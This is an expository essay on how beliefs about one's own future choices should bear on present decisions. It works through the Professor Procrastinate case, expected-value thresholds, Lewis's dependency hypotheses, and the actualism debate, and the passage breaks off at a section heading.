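# How beliefs about one's own future choices should affect present decisions

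## The two-stage choice and the terms needed to discuss it

Many decisions turn out well only if the person who makes them later follows through, and she may not. A lecturer who agrees to teach a summer course helps her students if she teaches it well, but wastes their summer if she doesn't. Philosophers in ethics and in decision theory (the study of how to choose, given what one believes and wants) disagree on how her beliefs about her later choice should affect her present one. Some doubt that a person who is still making up her mind can have such beliefs at all.

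Most of the argument in ethics uses one example, Professor Procrastinate. Holly Smith, then publishing as Holly Goldman, introduced it in 1978, and the version here is from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019). A graduate student who is about to present a paper as a job talk asks Procrastinate to review it. If Procrastinate agrees and reviews it, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student goes to someone else, gets mediocre comments and ends up with a second-rate offer. If she agrees and then doesn't review it, the student gets no offer. In the encyclopedia's version, it is a fact that she would not do the review. If we assume only that she probably would not, we can also ask how her uncertainty should affect her decision.

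Let the three outcomes have the values 10 (agree and review), 0 (decline) and −10 (agree and not review). The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale, but the equal spacing is a substantive assumption. It means that keeping the promise is better than declining by exactly as much as breaking it is worse.

The case can be drawn as a tree that starts today with two branches, "agree" and "decline". "Decline" ends at 0. "Agree" leads to a second fork some days later, between "review", which ends at 10, and "don't review", which ends at −10. If a coin toss or a colleague settled the second fork, hardly anyone would object to Procrastinate's using a probability for it, but Procrastinate herself chooses there. Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, locates the difficulty at this point. Everyone agrees that a person's situation includes her own skills and the objects and other people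 around her, but it is unclear whether it also includes her own will.

The example works only if Procrastinate is able to write the review. As Baker puts it, she has a vice, not a compulsion. In *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, Goldman (1976) says that an agent is able now to do something later if she can take a first step now, would then be able to take a second, and so on until she reaches the act. Goldman can buy a Coke five minutes from now because she can get up from her desk, and if she did she could walk to the machine, and if she did that she could put in a quarter. By this test, Procrastinate is able today to review the paper next week, whether or not she would.

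People also fail at the second step for other reasons, such as ignorance and clumsiness. Goldman describes a faculty member, Jones, who ought to go to her office, attend a meeting and cast the deciding vote for a language requirement. A faulty notice has left the vote off the agenda, so if Jones went to the office, she would skip the meeting. Her case has the same structure as Procrastinate's but involves no weakness of character. Most of the later literature nonetheless discusses weakness, because the disagreement is sharpest there.

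### Plans, credences and two kinds of "ought"

A plan specifies one act for each point at which the agent will choose. Goldman calls this a sequence of acts. Jones, for example, can go to the office or stay at home. Each option opens two further acts, and each of those opens two more, so she has eight three-step sequences. Strictly, Goldman's sequences continue to the last act the agent could ever perform, so a full plan for Procrastinate would cover the rest of her life. If we simplify by stopping after two stages, she has three plans. Today she can carry out only the first step of any of them, so she can intend to write the review but cannot write it yet.

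A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Procrastinate's most important credence is her follow-through probability, which is her credence that she would take the later step if she took the present one. It is a self-prediction when she bases it on evidence, such as her record with earlier papers, rather than on having decided what she will do.

The expected utility of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent takes the option. It is easy to forget that these probabilities can depend on the option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he should not study because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it. He overlooks that studying changes his chance of passing. Procrastinate could make a similar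 mistake. If she fully expects to decline, her credence that she will review the paper is close to zero, but she cannot infer from this what would happen if she agreed.

"Ought" also has two senses. The objective ought concerns what a person should do given all the facts, including those she doesn't know, and the subjective ought concerns what she should do given her beliefs or evidence. In Goldman's example, a doctor gives penicillin for pneumonia to a patient with an undetected allergy to it, which is subjectively right but objectively wrong. Similarly, Procrastinate could have returned her last five papers on time and have every reason to trust herself, when in fact she would neglect this one. If what she would do later matters at all to what she ought to do now, the fact that she would neglect the paper bears on the objective ought, and her mistaken confidence bears on the subjective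 one.

Writers on Procrastinate have mostly discussed the objective ought, and have assumed that there is always a fact about what an agent would do if she acted otherwise. Goldman makes that assumption openly, grants that it is controversial, and thinks that versions with probabilities would be fairly easy to construct. Baker supposes that the professor knows every relevant fact and reasons well about them, so that what she objectively ought to do is also what she subjectively ought to do. With less than full knowledge the two can differ, and credences about one's own later choices then belong to the subjective ought. Neither ought settles whether the agent deserves praise or blame. Goldman treats that question separately, and so does this report, because declining could be the best thing for Procrastinate to do and still reflect badly on her.

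### Hypotheses about the later choice

What Procrastinate is unsure about is a pattern: what she would do after agreeing, together with what she would do after declining. The philosopher David Lewis provided a way to represent uncertainty of this sort in *Causal decision theory* (1981). In the definition that Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, quotes from him, a dependency hypothesis is a "maximally specific" proposition about which of the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present acts, in what way, and which do not. Exactly one such hypothesis is true. The agent usually doesn't know which, so she spreads her credence over several. Lewis then defines the expected utility of an option A as

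U(A) = Σ C(K) × V(AK),

where the sum runs over the dependency hypotheses K, C(K) is her credence in K, and V(AK) is the value she expects if she does A and K is true.

The definition does not mention later choices, but it has to cover them in a two-stage case. Procrastinate cares about the student's job, which depends on whether Procrastinate writes the review. A hypothesis that left open what she would do if she agreed would also leave open whether agreeing leads to 10 or to −10, so it would not be maximally specific.

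Gallow explains in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that, in the simplest setting, a dependency hypothesis is a conjunction of counterfactuals (statements of the form "if she did this, that would happen"), with one for each act now available. Procrastinate has two present acts, and after each she would either review the paper or not, so there are four hypotheses. For all four to be possible, she must be able to review the paper even after declining. Suppose, then, that the draft stays in her inbox, and that comments she volunteers after declining would reach the student too late to change anything, so declining is worth 0 whether or not she reviews the paper.

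| Hypothesis | If she agrees | If she declines | Value of agreeing | Value of declining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | she reviews | she reviews | 10 | 0 |
| Never | she does not | she does not | −10 | 0 |
| Only after agreeing | she reviews | she does not | 10 | 0 |
| Only after declining | she does not | she reviews | −10 | 0 |

The encyclopedia's Procrastinate is a case of "never", because she would not review the paper whether she agreed or declined. A less certain Procrastinate might have credence 0.05 in "always", 0.7 in "never", 0.2 in "only after agreeing" and 0.05 in "only after declining". Her follow-through probability is 0.25, the sum of her credences in "always" and "only after agreeing", the two hypotheses on which agreeing leads to a review. Only this sum matters for her decision, because declining has the same value in every row. If late comments would still help the student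 somewhat, with a value of 6, declining would be worth 6 under "always" and 0 under "only after agreeing", so she would have to distinguish between those two hypotheses.

Lewis requires that the agent's choice make no difference to which dependency hypothesis is true. Hypotheses about her own conduct can meet this requirement, even though whether she reviews the paper may well depend on what she does today, because each hypothesis covers both branches. "Only after agreeing" is true or false of her before she answers the student, and her answer determines which branch she takes without changing whether the hypothesis is true.

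There are more hypotheses to consider if she can do more today than say yes or no. Perhaps agreeing with a firm resolution to start tonight would lead to a review, but agreeing vaguely would not. Counting declining, she then has three present acts, each of which might or might not lead to a review, so there are eight hypotheses. People disagree about how finely to divide the present acts, and this explains some of the disagreement about Procrastinate.

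The four hypotheses also assume that what she would do on each branch is settled, which Lewis did not think was always true. In the more general version that Gallow describes, each hypothesis specifies the chances of the outcomes if the agent took each option. For Procrastinate, each hypothesis is a pair of numbers, the chance of a review after agreeing and the chance of one after declining. The four rows of the table are then the extreme cases (1, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and her follow-through probability is the average of the first number, weighted by her credences. Little in the debate about Procrastinate needs this refinement, and the four rows are easier to use.

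### What "depends" can mean

The statement that her later choice depends on her present one can mean at least three things. One is that the present act causes the later one. If she agrees, she has the paper on her desk, the student sends reminders, and she feels bound by her word, all of which lead her to write the review.

It can also mean that the later act would be different if the present one were. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two of the founders of causal decision theory, built a test on this idea. As Dorst sets it out in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, a state is independent of the choice between two acts if it would hold given one exactly when it would hold given the other. By that test, the review is independent of Procrastinate's answer under "always" and "never", and depends on it under the other two hypotheses.

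Causing an event usually makes a difference to whether it happens, but not always. In *Causation*, Lewis allows that one event can cause another through a chain of intermediate steps even though the second would have happened without the first. Suppose Procrastinate agrees to review a paper and writes the review because she promised to. Had she declined, a colleague would have pressed the paper on her and she would have reviewed it anyway. Her agreeing caused the review but made no difference to whether there was one. Decision theorists have argued about which notion their theory needs. Brian Hedden proposed in 2023 that a theory built on what would happen should be called counterfactual decision theory, and that it is better than causal decision theory. Gallow replies that the founders of causal decision theory were working with counterfactuals all along. Whichever notion the theory needs,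 the table records what Procrastinate would do.

The remaining sense is evidential. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that the next toss will land heads too, although the first toss doesn't affect the second. A person's choices can be related in the same way. Schwarz, in *Rational procrastination*, imagines a professor who has been putting off a phone call. If he is about to call now, that is evidence that he would also call this afternoon in a similar position, because he would have the same character both times. Likewise, Procrastinate might consider "always" more likely and "never" less likely on the supposition that she agrees, since agreeing is what a conscientious person does. Under either hypothesis, though, her answer makes no difference to whether she writes the review.

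Lewis's formula leaves out this kind of dependence because it weights each hypothesis by the agent's unconditional credence in it. Causal decision theory, which ranks options by what they can be expected to cause, uses these weights. Evidential decision theory ranks options by how good the outcome is expected to be given that one takes them, so it weights each hypothesis by the agent's credence in it given the act. Procrastinate could then have a credence of 0.25 about what she would do if she agreed and a credence of, say, 0.4 about what she will do given that she agrees.

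### The positions

Philosophers have defended five broad positions on cases like this one. On the expected-value view, Procrastinate should weigh each thing she can do now by how likely she thinks its possible results are, including her own later choices. Actualists judge an act by what the agent would go on to do if she did it, so they tell Procrastinate to decline if she would not write the review. Possibilists judge an act by the best course of action it can be part of, so they tell her to agree. Securitists judge only the courses of action that she can ensure by her present intentions, so their advice depends largely on whether a firm intention today would get the review written. The fifth position, resolute choice, comes from work on choice over time. That work distinguishes a naive chooser, who starts the best plan without asking whether she will keep to it, from a sophisticated chooser,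 who chooses now in light of what she will choose later. Defenders of resolute choice hold that she can instead adopt a plan and keep to it because she adopted it.

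## Weighing each option by what one would probably do next

The expected-value view gives a person's own later choices no special treatment. Frank Jackson defended it in *Procrastinate Revisited* (2014), and White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* states it as a general rule that at any moment a person should take whichever of her present options has the greatest expected value given her evidence. Procrastinate doesn't know how good the student's second-choice reader would be or whether she herself would write the review, and on this view she should treat both uncertainties the same way.

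### A later choice as one more uncertain fact

The main argument for the view starts from the fact that Procrastinate can only agree or decline today. When the time comes to write the review, she will be free to do something else. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, a blog post about sequences of choices, argues more generally that a person controls only what she does at the present choice point, so what would happen if she chose differently at some other time is irrelevant to her present decision. How likely Procrastinate is to write the review is relevant, because it affects what agreeing today would lead to.

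Another blog post, *Actualism and Complex Actions* (2009), compares one person at several times with several people at one time. Suppose your share of a joint project is useless unless your partner does hers, and you know she won't. You would be foolish to do your share merely because the two of you could succeed together. The post treats Procrastinate's later self as a partner of this kind. When the outcome is uncertain, the post uses expected value. If Procrastinate has a 50% chance of finishing on time, she should accept if accepting at those odds is worth more than declining, and otherwise decline.

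Someone might reply that the partner is another person, whereas Procrastinate will be responsible for her own failure. A defender of the view can agree that her responsibility affects whether to blame her if the review never arrives, but the student loses the job offer whoever is to blame.

The reason to use a probability is that she has to decide without knowing what she would in fact do, though that fact may be what counts for the objective ought. An earlier example of Jackson's convinced many consequentialists that an agent in this position should go by expected value. *A consequentialist distinction between what we ought to do and ought to try* (2008) points out that, oddly, the agent in this example is certain that the option with the greatest expected value is not the one that would turn out best.

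A case about later choices can have the same feature. Suppose the student offers Procrastinate a choice of two deadlines, Monday or Friday, and a colleague is ready to give comments worth 8 if she declines. She is sure that she would meet one deadline and miss the other, but has no idea which. Accepting either gives her even odds of 10 and −10, an average of 0, while declining gives 8. Declining is the only sensible choice, even though she knows that accepting one of the deadlines would lead to 10. The 2008 paper proposes as a compromise that we ought to do what has the most actual value but ought to try to do what has the most expected value. For someone deciding what to attempt, this is much the same advice as choosing by expected value.

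The view also works if there is no fact about what Procrastinate would do. Gallow illustrates the difficulty with a bet on a coin toss that costs $100 and pays $1 if it wins, so the bettor loses either $99 or $100. If nothing settles how the coin would land, neither "you would lose $99" nor "you would lose $100" is true. A formula that uses only credences in such statements gives both a weight of zero and scores the bet at 0, as if the bettor would lose nothing. Agreeing to the review would likewise score 0 however unreliable Procrastinate was. Lewis's hypotheses about chances avoid the problem, because a known chance of 0.25 that she would write the review affects her decision in the same way as a credence of 0.25 that she would.

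### The threshold

From Lewis's formula,

U(A) = Σ C(K) × V(AK),

we can derive a simple rule for the two-stage case. Write B for the value of the best outcome (agree and review), W for the worst (agree and not review) and S for the safe one (decline). If p is Procrastinate's follow-through probability, the formula gives

U(agree) = pB + (1 − p)W

U(decline) = S.

Agreeing is better when pB + (1 − p)W is greater than S. If we subtract W from both sides, this becomes p(B − W) > S − W, and so

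p > (S − W)/(B − W).

The right-hand side is a ratio of differences, so it depends only on how the outcomes are spaced.

| Best | Safe | Worst | She should agree if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −10 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 8 | −10 | 0.9 |
| 10 | −9 | −10 | 0.05 |

The top row is the original case. In the middle row, a colleague would give comments nearly as good as Procrastinate's, and in the bottom row, the student has hardly anyone else to ask. If Procrastinate has a 0.25 probability of following through, agreeing has an expected utility of −5 in all three cases. She should therefore decline in the first two and agree in the last, even though her character and record are the same in each.

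She doesn't need to be sure of her follow-through probability, either. If she thinks her chance of writing the review is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4, she can use the average, 0.25. Her estimate only has to put her on the right side of the threshold. In the bottom row, her best option is the same whether the true figure is 0.25 or 0.6, but in the top row it depends on which figure is right.

Schwenkler and Bierson, in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, call it "hedging" when a person takes a safe course because she might not follow through on the ideal one. They describe two ways in which likely failure can count against trying. The first, which they call disconnection, is that starting becomes less likely to achieve her goal. The second, increased cost, is that failing partway does harm of its own. For example, someone afraid of flying who accepts an invitation to a friend's distant wedding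 may not get there, after the friend has reserved a place for her and she has paid for a flight.

Compared with the safe course, success gains B − S and failure loses S − W. The rule therefore requires the odds of success, p/(1 − p), to be greater than the possible loss divided by the possible gain, (S − W)/(B − S). In the middle row of the table, the loss is 18 and the gain is 2, so Procrastinate needs odds better than 9 to 1. Disconnection alone cannot justify hedging, because if a failed attempt leaves everyone exactly where the safe course would have, S equals W, the threshold is zero, and any chance of success is worth taking.

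An option can therefore be worth choosing even if one probably won't follow through. White's example is Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green knows that if he went in to confess, he would probably turn round and walk out without saying anything. It could still be right to go in, because confessing matters a great deal and a failed attempt does little harm. If confessing is worth 100, staying outside 0, and going in and out again −2, he should enter as long as his chance of confessing is above 2/102, or about 0.02. White uses the case to show that someone who takes this view does not confuse an action's importance, which is reflected in the values, with her likelihood of performing it, which is p.

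White also describes a person who would like to call her mother on Mother's Day but usually says something cruel when she does. If a kind call is worth 10, an email 6 and a cruel call −10, she should call only if her chance of staying kind is above 0.8. That advice seems about right, and it allows her to call in a year when she has good reason to trust herself.

### Promises

The threshold is reliable only if the values used to calculate it are, and promises are hard to fit into those values. Suppose Procrastinate has already promised the review when she is offered a more attractive project that would leave no time for it. Her follow-through probability is still 0.25. Let c be the badness of breaking the promise. She is certain to break it if she takes the project, but she also has a 0.75 probability of breaking it if she sticks with the review, so the promise counts against the project by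 only 0.25c. If her follow-through probability were 0.05, the promise would count by only 0.05c. The less reliable she is, the less her promise counts against taking the project.

Schwenkler and Bierson think it clear that she may not drop the review on such grounds, even if the calculation favours it. They say she may hedge if she has not yet promised anything. Following the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, they explain that a promise works like a rule of chess. A player who has already moved her king can't castle, and it would miss the point to tell her how much castling would improve her position. A promise likewise excludes certain reasons from consideration rather than merely outweighing them. The exclusion has limits. Someone who has promised to attend a friend's party and then learns it will be in a casino may stay away if a relapse into gambling would put her family's finances at risk.

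So they object to weighing promises, not to predicting one's own conduct. A defender of expected value could answer that deliberately breaking a promise today is worse than drifting into breaking it later, and assign the two different values. If the difference is large enough, this restores the verdict that Procrastinate must stick with the review. But the formula doesn't specify how large the difference should be, and someone who sets it high enough to get the right answer has already decided what that answer is. White raises the related objection that the view can excuse giving in to a fault because one expects to give in eventually.

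### When the later choice comes up on both branches

Nothing Procrastinate did later could change the value of declining. Often, though, the same later choice affects the outcome whatever one does now. Suppose someone is deciding whether to enrol in an evening course, and will then either study or not. Enrolling and studying is worth 8. Enrolling and not studying wastes the fee and is worth −4. Studying from books at home without enrolling is worth 5, and doing neither is worth 0. Her credences in the four hypotheses about her later conduct are as follows.

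| Hypothesis | Credence | Value of enrolling | Value of not enrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| She studies regardless | 0.2 | 8 | 5 |
| She never studies | 0.4 | −4 | 0 |
| She studies only if enrolled | 0.3 | 8 | 0 |
| She studies only if not enrolled | 0.1 | −4 | 5 |

Applying Lewis's formula, we get

U(enrol) = 0.2 × 8 + 0.4 × (−4) + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × (−4) = 2

U(not enrol) = 0.2 × 5 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.5.

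She should enrol, by a modest margin.

She could easily make the mistake of using her overall credence that she will study to assess both options. Suppose she hasn't made up her mind and thinks she is as likely to enrol as not. Her credence that she would study if she enrolled is 0.5 (0.2 + 0.3), and her credence that she would study if she didn't is 0.3 (0.2 + 0.1), so her overall credence that she will study is 0.4. If she uses 0.4 for both options, enrolling scores 0.4 × 8 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.8, not enrolling scores 0.4 × 5 = 2, and she stays at home. A different guess about whether she will enrol would not change her decision, because her overall credence must lie between 0.3 and 0.5, and using a single figure for both options favours enrolling only if that figure is above 4/7, or about 0.57.

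Her mistake is to treat "I will study" as a state of the world that her decision leaves alone. The states in a decision table must be independent of the acts, as *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of a course text, points out, and this one is not, because enrolling makes her more likely to study. (If enrolling were also a sign that she was studious all along, evidential decision theory would use a figure above 0.5 for that branch.)

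To make the decision she doesn't need all four credences. Let p be the probability that she would study if she enrolled, and q the probability that she would study if she didn't. Then

U(enrol) = 8p − 4(1 − p) = 12p − 4

U(not enrol) = 5q.

Enrolling is better when 12p − 4 is greater than 5q. Since q is 0.3, p must be above about 0.46, and hers is 0.5. *Lecture 3: Causal Decision Theory*, a set of lecture notes, shows why this method works in general. We can calculate an act's expected utility by summing over dependency hypotheses, or by grouping the states in which the act has the same outcome and summing over outcomes. Both methods give the same total, and the only probabilities the second uses are those of each outcome if the agent performs the act.

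Different credences can therefore lead to the same scores. If her credences were 0.3 that she studies regardless, 0.5 that she never does, 0.2 that she studies only if enrolled, and 0 that she studies only if not enrolled, p would still be 0.5 and q would still be 0.3. Enrolling would still be worth 2 and not enrolling 1.5.

### What it is worth to know one's own dispositions

The two sets of credences do differ in how much she would gain by finding out which hypothesis is true. Suppose she could learn this before deciding. If she studies regardless, or only if enrolled, she would enrol and get 8. If she never studies, she would stay at home and get 0, and if she studies only when not enrolled, she would stay at home and get 5. With the original credences, her expected utility before she learns the answer is

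0.2 × 8 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.5.

Without the information, she would enrol and expect a value of 2, so the information is worth 2.5. With the other set of credences, the sum is 0.3 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 8 = 4, and the information is worth 2.

The difference comes from the cases in which she would change her mind. Left to herself, she enrols, a mistake that loses 4 if she never studies and 9 if she studies only when not enrolled. The original credences assign the second case a probability of 0.1, and the other credences assign it 0.

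Learning only what she would do if she enrolled would give her the full benefit of 2.5, because enrolling gives her 8 if she would then study, which is better than anything she could get at home, and −4 if she wouldn't, which is worse. Learning only what she would do if she stayed at home is worth much less. With the original credences, there is a 0.3 chance she would learn that she would study at home. She would then stay there for 5, since enrolling would be worth only 4 given that news. Otherwise she would enrol, with an expected utility of about 1.14. The average is 2.3, a gain of 0.3. She would therefore learn more of what she needs to know from a trial week of the course than from a week with a textbook.

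The calculation is simpler for Procrastinate. If her follow-through probability is below the threshold, she declines, and learning the truth helps her only if she would have written the review, so the information is worth p × (B − S), which is 2.5 when p is 0.25. Above the threshold she agrees, and the information is worth (1 − p) × (S − W). In the original case, its value peaks at 5 at the threshold and falls to 0.5 for someone who is 95% sure she would do the work.

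These figures are upper limits, since they assume that the information is certain and doesn't change her dispositions. A person who hears that she never studies might start studying, or might give up on a course she would otherwise have finished. Setting such effects aside, free information can't lower her expected utility, because she can ignore it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Nielsen (2024) with a proof that causal decision theory is the only decision theory that respects the value of information.

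### Plans with more than two stages

Most plans take more than one step to carry out. Suppose that after agreeing, Procrastinate has to read the paper and then write up her comments, and the student gets nothing unless she does both. She thinks that if she agreed, there is a 0.7 chance she would read the paper, and a 0.7 chance she would write the comments once she had read it. Her chance of doing both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, just under the threshold of 0.5. She should decline, even though she would be more likely than not to complete each step she reached. To reach the threshold, she would need a probability of about 0.87 at each step of a five-step plan, or about 0.93 at each step of a ten-step plan.

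The probabilities to multiply are conditional: each is the chance of taking a step if she has taken all the earlier ones. This matters if she is unsure what sort of person she is. Suppose she has credence 0.5 that she is steady, with a 0.9 chance of completing each step, and credence 0.5 that she is unsteady, with a 0.5 chance. Considered on its own, each step has a probability of 0.7. But the probability of completing both is

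0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.53,

which is above the threshold. If she had got as far as reading the paper, that would be some evidence that she was steady, and the chance of her finishing would be about 0.76 and not 0.7. The formula that Brian Skyrms proposed for causal decision theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia gives it, fits this kind of calculation well. It separates what the agent cannot now influence (here, whether she is steady) from what she can (whether the review gets written), works out an expected utility for each possibility of the former kind, and then averages.

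It can also matter at what stage a plan fails. Suppose Procrastinate could hand the paper back after a few days, while the student still had time to find someone else, and that this outcome is worth −2. She thinks that if she agreed, she would have a 0.3 chance of writing the review, a 0.6 chance of handing the paper back, and a 0.1 chance of neglecting it. Agreeing is then worth 3 − 1.2 − 1 = 0.8, which is better than declining. If she used −10 as the value of failure in the threshold formula, she would wrongly conclude that 0.3 was too low. She should instead use the probability-weighted average value of the ways she might fail, about −3.1, which lowers the threshold to 0.24.

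### Where the probabilities come from

Procrastinate can use her record to estimate how likely she is to write the review. If she has agreed to review twenty papers and reviewed five of them, 0.25 is a reasonable starting point. But she still has to decide which papers are relevant. Perhaps five of the twenty were, like this one, for students about to go on the job market, and she reviewed four of those. Then 0.8 might be a better estimate for this request, though five papers is a small sample. How far she should trust either estimate also depends on how accurately people predict their own behaviour, which psychologists have measured.

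A person's motives are also evidence of what she will do. Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, says philosophers have concentrated on unhappy cases, such as the one in which Procrastinate predicts from his long habit of procrastinating that he won't write a review he has strong reason to write. Hieronymi starts instead from happy cases, in which people predict that they will do what they have strong reason to do. Most predictions about oneself are probably of this kind. A parent who expects to collect her child from school this afternoon is unlikely to check how often she has done so before. Procrastinate should therefore think himself somewhat more likely to write the review because a student's job depends on it, unless he has let down students in the same position before.

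*Actualism and Complex Actions* also counts resolutions, long-term plans and commitments among a person's present options, provided that she can reasonably expect them to affect what she does later. Procrastinate might agree to write the review and also arrange to meet the student on Friday to go through the comments. If the meeting would raise her follow-through probability to 0.7 and its inconvenience has a disutility of 1, this option's expected utility is 7 − 3 − 1 = 3, compared with −5 for agreeing without arranging the meeting and 0 for declining. So she should ask how likely she would be to write the review after each of the things she could do today, including those that would make her more likely to write it.

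When a person estimates how likely she is to follow through, she can use her record of keeping similar resolutions as evidence, but she can't simply infer the likelihood from what she now intends. Otherwise, a professor who had already decided to neglect the paper could cite that decision as grounds for declining to help. White defends using self-predictions only when they don't rest on the person's current intentions about the later act.

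Even a prediction based on evidence may change while she deliberates. For the professor in Schwarz's phone-call example, leaning towards calling now is a sign that he would call this afternoon if he waited. Suppose calling this afternoon is worth 10, calling now 8 and never calling −10, so that he should wait only if the probability that he would follow through is above 0.9. While he leans towards waiting, he puts that probability at 0.6, so calling now has the higher expected value. As he reaches for the phone, the probability rises to 0.95, and waiting has the higher expected value. Schwarz calls this an unstable decision problem, because the more the professor is inclined towards either option, the better the other one looks.

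## Actualism: judging an act by what one would in fact do next

Actualists agree that what Procrastinate would do later affects what she ought to do now, but most of them focus on what she would in fact do rather than on her credence about it.

### A puzzle about utilitarianism

The view grew out of an argument about utilitarianism, the theory that a person ought to do whatever brings about the greatest balance of good over bad. In 1968 Hector-Neri Castañeda argued that utilitarians contradict themselves if they also accept the seemingly harmless rule that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the argument with a teacher, Tom, who on a warm day ought to open the window and shut the door. By the rule, he ought to do each of these things. But by the utilitarian standard, each must then do more good than any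 alternative, so opening the window must do more good than shutting the door, and shutting the door must do more good than opening the window.

Lars Bergström replied that the two acts are not alternatives, since Tom can do both. Dag Prawitz and Fred Westphal proposed giving each act a date and comparing it only with other things the person could do at that time. Harold Zellner then showed that dates don't remove the contradiction. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, illustrate his point with a case in which Bill could agree to teach Ted's class next week and then teach it, which would be best. He could also suggest George, a weaker teacher, which would be second best. But if Bill agreed, he wouldn't turn up. Agreeing and teaching is the best pair of acts open to him, but agreeing isn't the best thing he can do today, because he wouldn't then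 teach the class.

Zellner concluded that utilitarians should give up their principle. Other philosophers instead asked which acts a person should be comparing. Goldman and Jordan Howard Sobel independently published the first actualist theories in 1976. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) defended a rather different one.

### The definition and the case for it

On a simple definition of actualism, a person ought to do an act exactly when she can do it and its outcome would be better than the outcome of anything else she could do instead. The outcome includes everything she would go on to do, so Procrastinate ought to decline if she would neglect the paper.

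The answer can change when we describe the act more fully. It may be true both that she would neglect the paper if she agreed and that she would write the review if she agreed and arranged the Friday meeting with the student. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that actualists therefore use only statements that describe the circumstances completely. Agreeing and arranging the meeting counts as 9 after subtracting the inconvenience of the meeting, and she ought to do that.

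The best argument for actualism is that the student bears the consequences of what Procrastinate actually does. Agreeing to write the review is the first step of both the best and the worst course open to Procrastinate, and she would take the worst. The more a neglected review would harm the student, the stranger it is to tell Procrastinate that she ought to promise one.

Actualists can also explain why people should work on their own faults. The encyclopedia describes Apathetic Andy, who could give his spare money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Giving the money would be equally good after either evening, but Andy would do it only if he read Singer first. Someone who considers only what Andy could do has to say that either evening is permissible, while actualists say he ought to read Singer.

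### Jones and the duties she cannot jointly fulfil

The simple definition causes trouble when we apply it to sequences of acts as well as to single acts. Procrastinate ought to decline, because agreeing would lead to −10. But she can also agree and then write the review, and if she did, the result would be 10, which is better than declining. The definition therefore implies that she ought to decline and also that she ought to agree and write the review, but she can't do both.

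Goldman found the same difficulty in the case of Jones. Jones's best course is to go to the office and then to the meeting to vote for the language requirement. Her second-best is to stay at home, research her lectures and write the notes. But if she went to the office, she would talk to a student there and discourage him from seeking psychiatric help, which is the worst course of all. By the simple definition, Jones ought to carry out the whole sequence ending with the vote, and she also ought to stay at home.

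Goldman's remedy was to judge the steps in order. We first ask which of the acts Jones can do immediately would lead to the best results, which is staying at home. Then we consider only the acts that could follow that one, and so on. Jones ought to stay at home, then do her research, then write her notes rather than fix lunch. She has no duty to attend the meeting, because she could get there only by doing something she ought not to do. Sobel reached a similar result by considering only the lives that a person would actually lead if she took some first step now open to her.

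Jackson and Pargetter held that Procrastinate ought to decline and also that she ought to agree and review. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), a blog post, quotes their distinction between evaluating options and selecting the set of options to evaluate. Declining is the best of the options Procrastinate has today, while agreeing and reviewing is the best of the two-stage courses open to her. They objected to incompatible duties only when both come from the same set of options.

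They also agreed that an ethical theory should not make it impossible for someone to do everything she ought to, and argued that theirs doesn't. Procrastinate ought to decline only because she wouldn't write the review if she agreed. If she did agree and write it, as she can, that reason would not hold, so she would have had no duty to decline and would have done everything she ought to.

To keep both duties, Jackson and Pargetter have to reject the rule that Castañeda started from, since on their view Procrastinate ought to agree and review, but it is not the case that she ought to agree. Their verdicts also depend on how we divide up the options. In the encyclopedia's example, someone could go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, and he would kill someone if he didn't gamble. If we compare gambling with not gambling, he ought to gamble, although going to work would be better.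 Jackson and Pargetter can add that he ought to go to work when we compare all three, but he still needs to know which comparison to act on.

Their defence of the two duties also assumes that there is a definite fact about what Procrastinate would do. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), another blog post, considers a case in which it is only very likely that she would fail to write the review. Say her chance of writing it is 0.1, so that agreeing has an expected value of −8. If she agrees and does write it, her chance of doing so was still only 0.1. Her reason to decline was therefore just as strong, and she has failed in one of her two duties. The post concludes that her only duty is to decline, because people have reasons for single acts and not for sequences. It would be desirable for her to fail in that duty by agreeing and then writing the review, but she has no duty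 to do so.

### Getting out of a duty by being unreliable

Goldman's and Sobel's views avoid conflicting duties, but critics say they let people off too easily. Procrastinate could help the student with little sacrifice, and a more conscientious professor in her place would be obliged to. On these views, she has no such obligation because she is the sort of person who would neglect the paper.

Worse, actualists sometimes have to recommend doing serious harm. The encyclopedia's example is a murderer who would kill ten people later if he refrained from killing now, but nobody later if he killed one person now. Everyone agrees that he could refrain both times, but on the actualist view he ought to kill now.

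Jackson and Pargetter can say that by killing now he still violates a duty to kill nobody on either occasion. Goldman and Sobel can't say this, though they can say that if he refrained now, he would have a duty to refrain again when the second opportunity came. Cohen and Timmerman note that actualism doesn't by itself exempt him from criticism for following its recommendation. Exempting him requires a further assumption about how blame depends on duty. An actualist can reject that assumption and blame him for being someone who would otherwise kill ten people.

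She can also reply that her opponents excuse people too, since those who look only at what Andy could do allow him to spend the evening making his character worse. This shows the fault isn't unique to actualism, but it doesn't make the verdict on the murderer any easier to accept.

The charge is most damaging when the later failure comes from a present intention. If Procrastinate would neglect the paper only because she already plans to, then under the simple definition she should still decline, even though she could change her plan right now. Securitists try to fix this by not taking her present intentions as given.

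### A compromise that actualists never pick

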